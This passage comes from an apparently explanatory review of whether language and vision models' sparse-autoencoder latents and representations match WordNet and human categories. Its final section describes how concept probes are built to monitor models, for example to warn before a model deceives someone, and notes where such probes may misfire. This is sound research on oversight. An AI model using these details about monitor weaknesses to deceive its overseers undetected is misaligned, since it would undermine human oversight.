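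These results are good evidence that some latents match WordNet categories one-to-one, at least within ImageNet. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so it can't have learned the category "whale" from text. But whales look alike, and the result may not hold for categories that people distinguish by use or origin. Olson and colleagues also trained the autoencoders on ImageNet, whose images are already sorted into WordNet classes.

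Nobody seems to have published a similar count for a language model, so we don't know what share of a model's latents fit a synset. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses published autoencoders to study relations between pairs of WordNet words, such as dog and animal, but it doesn't test whether a latent fits a synset. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) comes closer by testing latents one at a time against parts of speech, in about 200,000 tokens of text. For many of the early-layer latents that are active on a large share of tokens, a token's part of speech predicted the latent's activity with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, "noun" is a far broader category than almost any synset.

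The answer would also depend on the dictionary's size and the random seed, since the latents vary with both. A dictionary of 16,000 latents can't have one for each of WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets, and a dictionary of 131,072 would need 63% of its latents to do so.

### Splitting and absorption

In a hierarchy, a latent for dogs should be active only where the latent for animals is active too. Two effects of training can prevent this. One is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent. For example, "mathematics" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent in Gemma 2 2B that was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that was active on tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because anyone who wants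 the general category can add the two latents together.

The other is feature absorption, which is harder to spot. The general latent is still there and looks normal, but it stays inactive on some cases where a more specific latent activates instead.

To see why training favours this, suppose that a model's activation is (1, 0) for an animal other than a dog and (1, 1) for a dog. The first number stands for animal and the second for whatever is special about dogs. An autoencoder with two latents can rebuild both activations perfectly in two ways. In the first, an animal latent has direction (1, 0) and a latent for the special part has direction (0, 1), so a dog activates both. In the second, the dog latent has direction (1, 1)/√2, which already includes "animal", and the animal latent is inactive on dogs. The standard training loss adds λ times the sum of the latents' values.

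| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent on a cat | 1 | 1 |
| Animal latent on a dog | 1 | 0 |
| Dog latent on a dog | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for a dog | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Absorption lowers the loss by 0.59λ for every dog and doesn't change it for other animals. The encoder can easily learn it, because an animal latent that computes the first number minus the second gets 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Training also favors absorption in autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active, because it frees a place for another latent.

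Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating wherever the specific feature was present.

They found the same thing in language models, using spelling as a test because the right answers are known. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent was active on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. When the researchers removed the "short" latent, the model lost much of its preference for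 "S" as the first letter of "short". Removing it had no significant effect if they first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, so the model's knowledge of the spelling was stored in that latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. No latent identified first letters as well as a linear probe did.

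A mismatch with WordNet may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the model. In the toy example, the model represents the dog as an animal in the same way as the cat, and a probe that reads the first number would classify both correctly. But someone who looked only at the latents would conclude that the model has a category of "animals except dogs".

### When one latent's tokens contain another's

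To find a hierarchy among latents, researchers usually treat latent A as the parent of latent B if A is active on nearly all the tokens where B is active. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used a version of this rule on Pythia 160M. They trained autoencoders at seven points in the model's training and identified 51 latents that appeared and persisted through most of it, which they call the scaffold.

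They then asked whether the containment links were taxonomic, like the link from animal to dog. They counted a link as taxonomic if the parent and child latents shared at least four of the eight tokens on which each was most active. Otherwise they counted it as predictive, meaning that one latent helps to predict where the other will be active without being a more general version of it. By this measure, 99.6% of the 916 links in the scaffold and 95.2% of 3,409 other links were predictive.

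The measure behind these figures would give a similar result even if the latents formed a perfect taxonomy, so the figures are not strong evidence against one. A parent has only eight top tokens, and a child must share four of them to count as taxonomic. If no two children share a token, at most two can qualify. An "animal" latent with ten such children would have at least eight links counted as predictive, or 80%, even if all ten were kinds of animal.

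Stecher and colleagues also left out most of the latents that could match a synset, because they counted a latent as alive only if it was active on at least 0.5% of tokens. Few words for animals are that common, and most of Yang and colleagues' matches were with latents active on less than 0.1% of tokens.

The researchers' detailed example is more convincing. One latent in the scaffold is active on words that open a sentence by framing it, such as "Although" and "Despite". The latents below it include one for fragments around slashes and another for hashtags and function words, neither of which is a kind of framing word. Whatever the true percentage is, containment in Pythia therefore often has nothing to do with the is-a relation.

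Another result from the same model bears on whether it uses categories that people can recognise. When Stecher and colleagues removed the 32 scaffold latents with the clearest labels, the model's prediction error hardly changed (+0.001). Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and other debris, raised the error by 0.91, although the uncertainty was large (0.06 to 2.55).

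Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tree SAE* why containment produces false parents. In an autoencoder for GPT-2, they found a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" that was also very weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The containment rule therefore made the latent for political parties a child of the time latent. Another latent was active on a fifth of all tokens, had no clear meaning, and appeared to be the parent of most of the narrower latents they could interpret.

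They propose a second condition to rule out such pairs. They train a probe to detect where the child is active, and require both the child's and the parent's directions to be similar to the probe's. A latent for time words fails this test as a parent of "Republican" because its direction is not similar enough to that of the probe for "Republican". The condition is sensible, but it shows only that the two latents have something in common. "Leash" might pass as a parent of "dog" if the model's activations for the two words were similar enough and the containment rule held.

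### Requirements for a hierarchy of latents

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, drew up a fuller list of requirements, based partly on older research on taxonomies:

- Each latent corresponds to a concept that people can understand.
- A child is more specific than its parent.
- The children of one parent are similar to each other.
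- Whenever a child is active, its parent is active too.
- On average, the parent is at least as strongly active as the child.
- An active parent usually has at least one active child.
- The parent's activity rises and falls with that of its children.

They tested six kinds of autoencoder on three models' representations of images. For most kinds, they had to build the hierarchy themselves from how often latents were active together in 500,000 images, and they evaluated it on another 500,000.

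A standard autoencoder did well on the requirements about meaning. About a third of its latents had a place in the hierarchy, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. It did badly on the requirements about strength, because a parent's activity bore little relation to its children's. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, in which a strongly active child reduces its parent's activity without switching it off. The toy example shows why this could happen. If the animal latent is at half strength on a dog and the dog latent supplies the rest, the penalty is 1.62λ, between 2λ for separate latents and 1.41λ for full absorption.

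Full absorption is hard to see in these results because the researchers' method links only latents that are active together. If the animal latent is inactive on dogs, it is never active with the dog latent, so the link from animal to dog doesn't appear. The hierarchies were also much shallower than WordNet's, and most had only two levels.

Many of the links wouldn't belong in WordNet anyway. Grandien and colleagues allow any relation between a general and a specific concept, so a tennis racket can come under tennis. In one of their examples, a latent for birds has angels below it, probably because of the wings, and a latent for chickens has eggs below it. Another example comes from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. There, "pool" has both swimming pools and billiard tables below it, seemingly because English uses the same word for both, while WordNet keeps them in separate synsets.

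### Autoencoders with a hierarchy built in

Several groups have tried to prevent absorption by changing the autoencoder. The simplest change is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bart Bussmann and three others named after Russian nesting dolls. It divides its latents into groups and requires the first group to rebuild the activation alone, then the first and second together, and so on. The reconstruction loss is the sum of the errors:

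*L* = ‖ *x* − *x̂*₁ ‖² + ‖ *x* − *x̂*₁ − *x̂*₂ ‖² + …

where *x̂*₁ is the first group's contribution and *x̂*₂ is the second's. Suppose the animal latent is in the first group and the dog latent is in the second. If the animal latent is inactive on a dog, the first group's error is 1² + 1² = 2. If it is active, the error is 1. Absorption still saves 0.59λ in the penalty, but it now costs 1 in the error, so it no longer pays unless λ is above about 1.7.

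*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general latent its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 specific latents. The small autoencoder runs only when the general latent is active, and only one of its latents can be active at a time. This design follows the geometry that Park and colleagues found in Gemma.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues' Tree autoencoder can have more than two levels. It assigns each latent a parent and sets the latent to zero whenever the parent is zero. During training, it moves long-inactive latents to parents that are often active or whose activations the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

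Matryoshka and Tree autoencoders both show less absorption than standard ones, and the Tree design produced considerably more pairs that meet both of its designers' conditions. Muchane and colleagues' version rebuilt Gemma's activations better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of general latents, though it had many more latents in total. It also shared more of its most active latents between versions of the same sentence in different languages. When the top eight latents for English were compared with the top eight for French, an average of 8.4 of the 16 were not shared, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

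But when the design guarantees that a child is active only if its parent is, finding this pattern isn't evidence about the model. Like Ward's method, the autoencoder would produce a tree even from activations that had no hierarchy. The design also fixes the answers to some questions that ontologists argue about. In Muchane and colleagues' version, siblings exclude each other and each specific latent has one parent, so a single latent for dogs couldn't be under both canine and domestic animal. Autoencoders trained to fit a given ontology provide even weaker evidence.

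The design doesn't determine which latents end up under which parent, so the content of the tree could still be evidence. So far, Muchane and colleagues have shown this mainly through examples. One of their general latents is for marriage, and below it are latents for engagement, marriage and divorce. These clearly belong together, but a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. Another general latent is for the Bay Area, and below it is a latent for Stanford, which is part of the Bay Area rather than a kind of it.

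Grandien and colleagues' measurements suggest that a hierarchy built into an autoencoder can fail to place specific concepts under general ones. On image data, the children in Muchane and colleagues' design were active together with their parents, as intended, but were hardly ever more specific. The Matryoshka version described above also produced mostly general latents, with no clear difference in level between parents and children. A different version, which nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary, did best, with 1,147 latents at the third level or deeper, compared with 80 for the standard autoencoder. Because this version doesn't assign parents in advance, its depth is better evidence of structure in the activations than a tree the design requires, though its training still encourages depth.

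### Real families and made-up ones

It is more informative to take a standard autoencoder and check whether WordNet's groups stand out from random ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, did this for Pythia 160M, starting from a theory of when a dictionary should represent a whole family of concepts with one latent. Suppose an activation contains *k* fruits at once, and each fruit's vector is the sum of a shared "fruit" part of length 1 and a part of its own of length α. If each active latent costs λ, then

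cost with a latent for each fruit = λ*k*

cost with one latent for "fruit" = α²*k* + λ

The single latent has the lower loss when λ is above α²*k*/(*k* − 1). For three fruits and α² = 0.5, this threshold is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues call it absorption when the general latent replaces the specific ones in this way, whereas Chanin and colleagues use the same term for a specific latent that replaces the general one on some inputs.

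The theory accurately predicted the switch in artificial data, but it is harder to apply to text, because the word "apple" usually refers to just one fruit. With *k* = 1, the loss is α² + λ for the single latent and λ for separate latents, so the single latent never has the lower loss. Zhang and colleagues replaced *k* with the number of children in the WordNet family, which they acknowledge was a modelling choice.

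Their first test failed. They had preregistered a prediction that how often a family's words share the same most active latent would correlate with the threshold at −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, and they traced most of it to family size. They then used 50 families to develop a measure of how closely the dictionary's directions match the parent compared with the children. According to the theory, the directions should match the parent less closely, relative to the children, in families with a higher threshold.

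They settled every detail of this measure before testing it on new families. Adjusted for family size, the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.91 at layer 11 (41 families), close to the results on the original 50 families. As a control, they replaced each family's children with children from other families, keeping family sizes the same where possible. In 500 attempts, the made-up families never gave as strong a correlation.

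This control is better than most in this area because it compares real WordNet families with made-up families of real nouns. It doesn't match the two for word frequency, depth in the hierarchy or similar spelling, so one of these could explain part of the result. The measure also differs between the two layers. With the version that worked at layer 6, the real families did no better than the made-up ones at layer 11.

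Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. Adding a family's parent direction at layer 6 raised the score of the parent's name, relative to other categories, by 0.052. Reversing the direction lowered the score by 0.047, and random directions barely changed it. But adding a child's direction also raised it by 0.052. The experiment shows that the directions for a WordNet family affect what Pythia predicts, but not that the parent's direction has a different effect from a child's.

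## Whether models share categories with each other and with people

Zhang and colleagues found traces of WordNet's families in one small model. If models that differ in design, size and training data all arrange words in the same way, the arrangement is unlikely to be an accident of any one model. It may reflect divisions that exist in the world. Good ontologies are meant to describe those divisions too, so WordNet and the models would match because both are roughly right.

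But language models could also agree because they all learn from much the same human text. Comparing them with vision models partly avoids this problem, because a vision model can learn from pictures alone.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, the objects are events in the world, and their shadows are pictures and sentences.

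"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models to develop similar representations. A model that handles many tasks has few representations to choose from, because most would fail at least one of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these representations. Training also favours simple solutions, so a large model shouldn't settle on a needlessly complex one.

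They also derive the result for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. One common kind of training teaches a model to tell observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. In the idealised world, this leads to vectors with dot products

*x*(*a*) · *x*(*b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / ( *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*) ) ] + *c*

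where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together and *c* is a constant. Because pictures and sentences both correspond one-to-one with events, these probabilities are the same for both. The vision model and the language model therefore end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant.

Nava and Wyart's measure of co-occurrence compares the same two quantities. So even in the ideal case, the models share only a table of which things occur together, and that table doesn't mark category boundaries.

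Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one-to-one. Huh and colleagues point out that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect image and language models to agree only to the extent that pictures and sentences share information.

### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. Because two models' vectors have different numbers of dimensions and different axes, they can't be compared directly, so the researchers listed each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours in common.

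The table shows how this works for six captioned pictures in two imaginary models, with *k* = 2.

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | dog, cat | dog, shark | 0.5 |
| cat | dog, wolf | dog, trout | 0.5 |
| shark | dolphin, trout | dolphin, wolf | 0.5 |
| dolphin | shark, trout | dog, cat | 0 |
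| trout | shark, dolphin | shark, cat | 0.5 |

The average is 0.5, but two lists picked at random would share 0.4 of their entries on average, because each item has only five possible neighbours. In general, the score expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1) for lists of *k* neighbours drawn from *n* items.

Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

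### Correcting for chance and scale

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why large models can look more alike than they are. First, with a fixed number of items, measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated vectors. CKA compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs of layers, and two with 30 layers each have 900, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

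To correct for both, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, found the best score across all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. They took τ as the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, and computed

corrected score = ( score − τ ) / ( 1 − τ )

with anything below zero set to zero. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For CKA, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

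Even this agreement depends on how many items there are to choose from. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have only a handful of other vehicles near it, so a vision model and a language model both pick those. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find cars in the same pose, and the language model can find captions about the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for one such pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times what chance would give, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 after the same enlargement.

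When they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score for vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organise the items within a category differently.

Their test on ImageNet's photographs fits this conclusion less neatly. They correlated the distances in a vision model with those in a language model that read long descriptions of the same photographs, and compared this correlation with the one between vision models. Within a class, the correlation between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the correlation between vision models. For distances between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the vision models that agreed least. By this measure, the models shared the order within classes about as well as the arrangement of the classes.

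Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer gain agreement with vision models as they get better at reasoning tests, which may be partly due to the captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and correlated their scores on a general knowledge exam with their agreement with a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. So models with higher scores still tended to agree more with the vision model when the captions described the pictures well.

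Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that a gap between vision and language models will remain however large the models become, because it comes from the data. On their two sets of human-written captions, vision and language models shared just over three neighbours in ten, compared with about five in ten for two models of the same kind.

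### Similar distances without shared boundaries

If the gap closed, the models would agree on how similar a dolphin is to a shark, but that wouldn't show that they have the categories "fish" and "mammal".

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' minimum spanning trees as well as their neighbours. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. More capable vision and language models agreed more on which items to link. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement was much weaker and hardly grew with capability.

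The lengths of the links affect the categories because a standard way to group items is to cut the longest links. Here are three imaginary models that each place five animals along a line and have the same four links.

| Model | trout to shark | shark to dolphin | dolphin to seal | seal to dog | Cutting the longest link separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | fish from mammals |
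| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | sea animals from land animals |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no clear groups |

Models A and B match on every link, but only A divides the animals where WordNet does. Two models that both placed the animals as C does would match on every distance, even though neither would have any boundaries.

A low score doesn't show that two models have different categories, either. Both could keep fish well apart from mammals, but one could arrange the mammals by size and the other by habitat. They would then share few close neighbours even though they have the same two categories.

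Philosophers call a version of this objection the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs in response to dogs and also to foxes at dusk. It could stand for "dog" and misrepresent the foxes, or it could stand for "dog or fox at dusk" and be accurate every time. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that the measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't solve this problem, and suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but objects to the claim that they converge on reality. In Huh and colleagues' formal account, that reality is a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation, so representations couldn't come to resemble it.

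### Carrying words from one model to another

Interventions show more directly how models use their representations. For each of 1,456 words, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word at that point or later. They then compared how these directions were arranged in 23 language models. In the late layers, the average CKA between models from different families was 0.78. It was 0.64 for the models' unembedding vectors and 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words.

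They then looked for a rotation that maps one model's directions onto another's. They fitted it on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The transferred directions mostly had the expected side effects. Across about 2,500 other words, their effects correlated at 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own directions. This is good evidence that language models use words in similar patterns.

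The same method worked, less strongly, between language models and image classifiers that had never processed text. Adding the transferred direction for a class raised the odds of that class about twentyfold relative to the others, though the classifier's own direction had more than four times as much effect on the log odds. About two thirds of the increase also went to the class's siblings in WordNet, so the transferred direction mostly represented the family and only partly the individual class. The part specific to the class still put it ahead of all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

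This fits the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that models converge on real divisions. But the classifiers learned ImageNet's classes, which come from WordNet, so they weren't independent of human categories. Vision models trained without labels agreed with language models in their activations, but Murphy and Brostow found no such agreement in the directions that affect output. They suggest that agreement there requires training towards a meaningful output, such as class names. If so, people's choice of classes may explain much of the match with WordNet's families.

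### Comparing latents across models

These comparisons don't require either model to have a list of categories. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) treats that as a separate assumption. Its version of the Platonic hypothesis holds that all observations come from one underlying space, and a second hypothesis adds that the space is sparse, meaning that only a few concepts are active in any one observation. Researchers who compare autoencoder latents across models rely on both hypotheses.

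Researchers match latents across models by the texts that activate them, because each model has its own activation space. A latent with no match in another model is only weak evidence that the models differ, because two dictionaries for the same model can also differ in most of their latents. Some researchers avoid matching by training one autoencoder on several models at once, but this takes a lot of compute and may reconstruct the activations poorly.

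Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, found a way to copy labels from one model to another with less work. They started with a published dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, each with a short description, and called it a Concept Atlas. They ran Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 500,000 passages and recorded how strongly each Gemma latent and each unit in Llama's layers responded to each passage. They used these records to build a table that expresses every Llama unit as a mixture of Gemma latents. In the simplest version, each entry is the correlation between one unit and one latent.

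To find a chess unit in Llama, the researchers looked up the Gemma latent for "Chess-related terminology and figures" and picked the Llama unit with the highest score. The passage that activated this unit most was a commentary on a series of moves in the base version of Llama, and a text about chess software in the version trained to follow instructions. The match for a latent about dreams was looser. The top passage was about a hallucination in one version and about someone waking up as a plane landed in another.

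These examples show that labels can carry over well enough to be useful for searching a model, but they are much weaker evidence that Gemma and Llama divide topics in the same places. The procedure always returns a best match, even if Llama has no unit for the category, and a unit for sleep, dreams and hallucinations would probably be the best match for "dreams". The three models that received the labels were variants of the same Llama model, so they aren't three independent confirmations. When Puri and colleagues used a single transferred direction to steer a model's writing, the text was often incoherent and repeated similar tokens endlessly, so they combined several related latents.

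### Models and people

If models share an arrangement of concepts, people may share it too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested this with a reverse-dictionary task, in which they gave a model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. After 24 worked examples, Llama 3 70B found the right word for 89% of descriptions of everyday objects. The researchers used the vector from which the model predicted the word as its representation of the concept.

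They did the same with 66 other models. The better a model was at the task, the more its distances between concepts resembled Llama 3 70B's. Models with more than 70% correct answers formed a tight cluster, while those below 50% differed from one another.

Llama's distances also predicted human judgments. They had a 0.78 correlation with people's ratings of how similar two words are, compared with 0.46 for fastText. In another test, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Llama's vectors gave the same answer 52% of the time and fastText's 43%, compared with 33% for guessing.

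The descriptions may have helped, because dictionary definitions usually name a more general category. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" places the moon among the satellites, so part of the human classification was in the input. But fastText and Llama differ enough to show that Llama's vectors contain a good deal of what people know about similarity.

The match is much worse when people and models have to decide for themselves what matters about a concept. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated two psychology experiments on 21 models. Participants read an abstract word, such as "justice", and listed the properties or situations that came to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into types, which in the first experiment were sensory and motor experience, emotions and internal states, social life, and associations with other words.

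For each type, the researchers correlated how often people and a model mentioned it across the words. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Models gave many more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states. People were given German words and the models English translations, which may explain part of the gap. But a second experiment with different words and another way of sorting the answers gave a similar result, 0.33 compared with 0.91. An AI model sorted the answers in both experiments. When the researchers sorted three models' answers themselves as a check, the correlations barely changed.

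Chlapanis and colleagues show that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which come from three different companies, also resembled one another more than they resembled people. This is a problem for the argument that agreement between models reflects the world, because these models agree on a pattern that people don't share. Perhaps they agree because they all learned from text, and people seldom write down the feelings that a word calls up.

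The models do have the human categories to some extent. When models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or colour, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, not far below the 0.89 that people would reach with each other. Larger models did better at this, though not at listing properties. Chlapanis and colleagues also found sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 3 that track human categories such as sensory and social. Steering the model along these latents made it list more properties of the corresponding type. So a model can have latents for people's categories and apply those categories when asked, without relying on them as people do.

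### People and ontologies

Matching people can conflict with matching WordNet. In WordNet, a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, but people treat membership as a matter of degree. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured this in the 1970s by asking people how good an example of a category various things were. *From Tokens to Thoughts* uses her ratings and a later set that also records how certain people were that an item belonged to the category. The lists include squash as a poor example of a fruit and a band-aid as a poor example of clothing. Rosch's ratings for birds include "bat", which zoologists classify as a mammal.

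If a category vector satisfied Park and colleagues' theorems exactly, all members would project on it equally, so it would contain no information about which members are typical. If robins projected further than penguins on a real model's bird vector, the model would fit the ontology less closely but match people's judgments better. Most of the models in *From Tokens to Thoughts* reproduced people's typicality ratings poorly, though, so a model that departs from WordNet doesn't necessarily have humanlike categories.

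The same study also asks whether people's categories are less efficient than the models' groups. One cost of a grouping is the information it keeps about individual items,

*I* = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*

where *N* is the number of items and *n* is the size of each group. Eight items in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, since knowing the group halves the possibilities. The other cost is how far the items' vectors lie from the average of their group. The models' groups had the lower total cost, which the researchers take as a sign that people give up efficiency to preserve nuance. But the distances are between the model's own vectors, and the method that formed the models' groups looks for groups with small distances. The human categories could hardly have won.

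People also prefer some levels of a hierarchy to others. Most people who see a poodle call it a dog, not a poodle or a mammal. Psychologists call this preferred level the basic level. It can shift with expertise, so a breeder may well say "poodle". WordNet doesn't mark the basic level. It records the link from dog to canine in the same way as the link from mammal to vertebrate, although children learn the word "dog" much earlier than "vertebrate".

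*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) studies the kinds of thing that Italian speakers name within 187 basic-level categories. For each category, the researchers took the examples that people named most and least readily, then tested which one a model scored as more natural in a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y". Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, favoured the more readily named example 47% of the time when the two differed least in how readily people named them, and 61% when they differed most. Guessing would give 50%, so this model only weakly reflected the larger differences and did not reflect the smallest ones.

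## How monitors are built from fixed lists of concepts

Engineers who want a warning before a model deceives someone can't wait for researchers to agree on which categories the model has. Instead, they often write a list of concepts, train a probe for each one, and run the probes while the model works. Each probe has a name, a written definition and a set of examples, so when one raises an alarm, someone can compare the conversation with the definition and decide whether the alarm was right. Sparse autoencoders don't offer this, because their latents are labeled only after training and nobody can request a latent for a particular concept.

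*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* points out that a fixed list of concepts imposes a framework that people chose in advance. Such a list can still be useful for monitoring if the probes work.

### From a definition to an alarm

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, carried out the whole procedure for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They chose these four somewhat arbitrarily, as a trial for a much longer list.

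They first wrote a definition of each concept, then needed passages that differed in the concept and little else. If all the passages with ambition came from business news and all those without it came from a cookbook, a probe could score well by detecting business. To avoid this, they collected 30,000 short passages from old books and had GPT-4o write pairs of new passages modelled on them, one with the concept and one without. In one original, Miss Anstice wants the girls to understand something. In the new version with ambition, Jake aims to reach a million followers, and in the one without it, Sarah needs the followers to see something.

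GPT-4o doesn't always write what a prompt asks for, so the researchers had it label every passage again. They revised the labelling prompt until GPT-4o's labels were more than 90% accurate on at least 360 passages that students had labelled by hand, and they kept only the pairs whose two labels differed. This left 8,296 passages for investigation, 15,350 for envy and numbers in between for the other two. Some of the students' labels were a matter of opinion, so a probe that agrees with GPT-4o's labels 91% of the time may agree with people at a different rate.

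The next step was to train a linear probe on every layer of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the probes for ambition on held-out passages in three of these models, where guessing would give 50%. The first figure in each cell is for a probe that uses the whole activation, and the second is for a probe with only 80 parameters.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Last layer |
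|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 81% / 82% | 91% / 80% | 92% / 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% / 81% | 91% / 83% | 90% / 86% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 69% / 74% | 89% / 82% | 89% / 85% |

With random labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probes weren't simply memorising. But the held-out passages came from the same generator and prompt as the training passages, and Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may overstate how well the probes would do on other text.

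More surprisingly, a probe scored 87% on Llama's input vectors, averaged over the passage, before the model had processed anything. On short passages, then, much of the success could come from vocabulary alone. To test longer texts, the researchers had a language model write 50 stories for each concept, each 32 sentences long, with the concept appearing only in the two sentences that joined the paragraphs. The average output of the layer-13 ambition probe rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and stayed below it elsewhere. The probe was reading the activation for the latest word. When it read the average over the whole story so far instead, the rise and fall disappeared, because two sentences about ambition hardly change the average of thirty others. A monitor for long conversations therefore needs what the model computes from the context, and can't rely on a running average of the text.

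Abdelwahab and colleagues counted a concept as present when the probe's output was above 0.5. This is a natural threshold when half of the passages contain the concept, as in their training data. In ordinary use, most concepts are absent from most passages, so an engineer would probably set the threshold higher to reduce false alarms, even though the probe would then miss more cases.

Once trained, the probes take little compute to run. A probe on Llama has 4,096 weights, so 8,000 probes would add about 33 million multiplications per token, less than half a percent of what an 8-billion-parameter model already performs. Checking the text with a second language model would take far more compute. It would also be of little help if the first model's text were deceptive, because the second model would have only that text as input.

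### Eight thousand probes from SUMO and WordNet

HatCat, an open-source project, monitors a model for about 8,000 concepts at once, using probes it calls lenses. The developers start from SUMO and WordNet, then have the model define each concept "in its own words". This may make the lenses fit the model better, but it weakens one advantage of using an ontology. If the model's concept of deception differs from SUMO's, the lens may detect the model's concept under SUMO's name.

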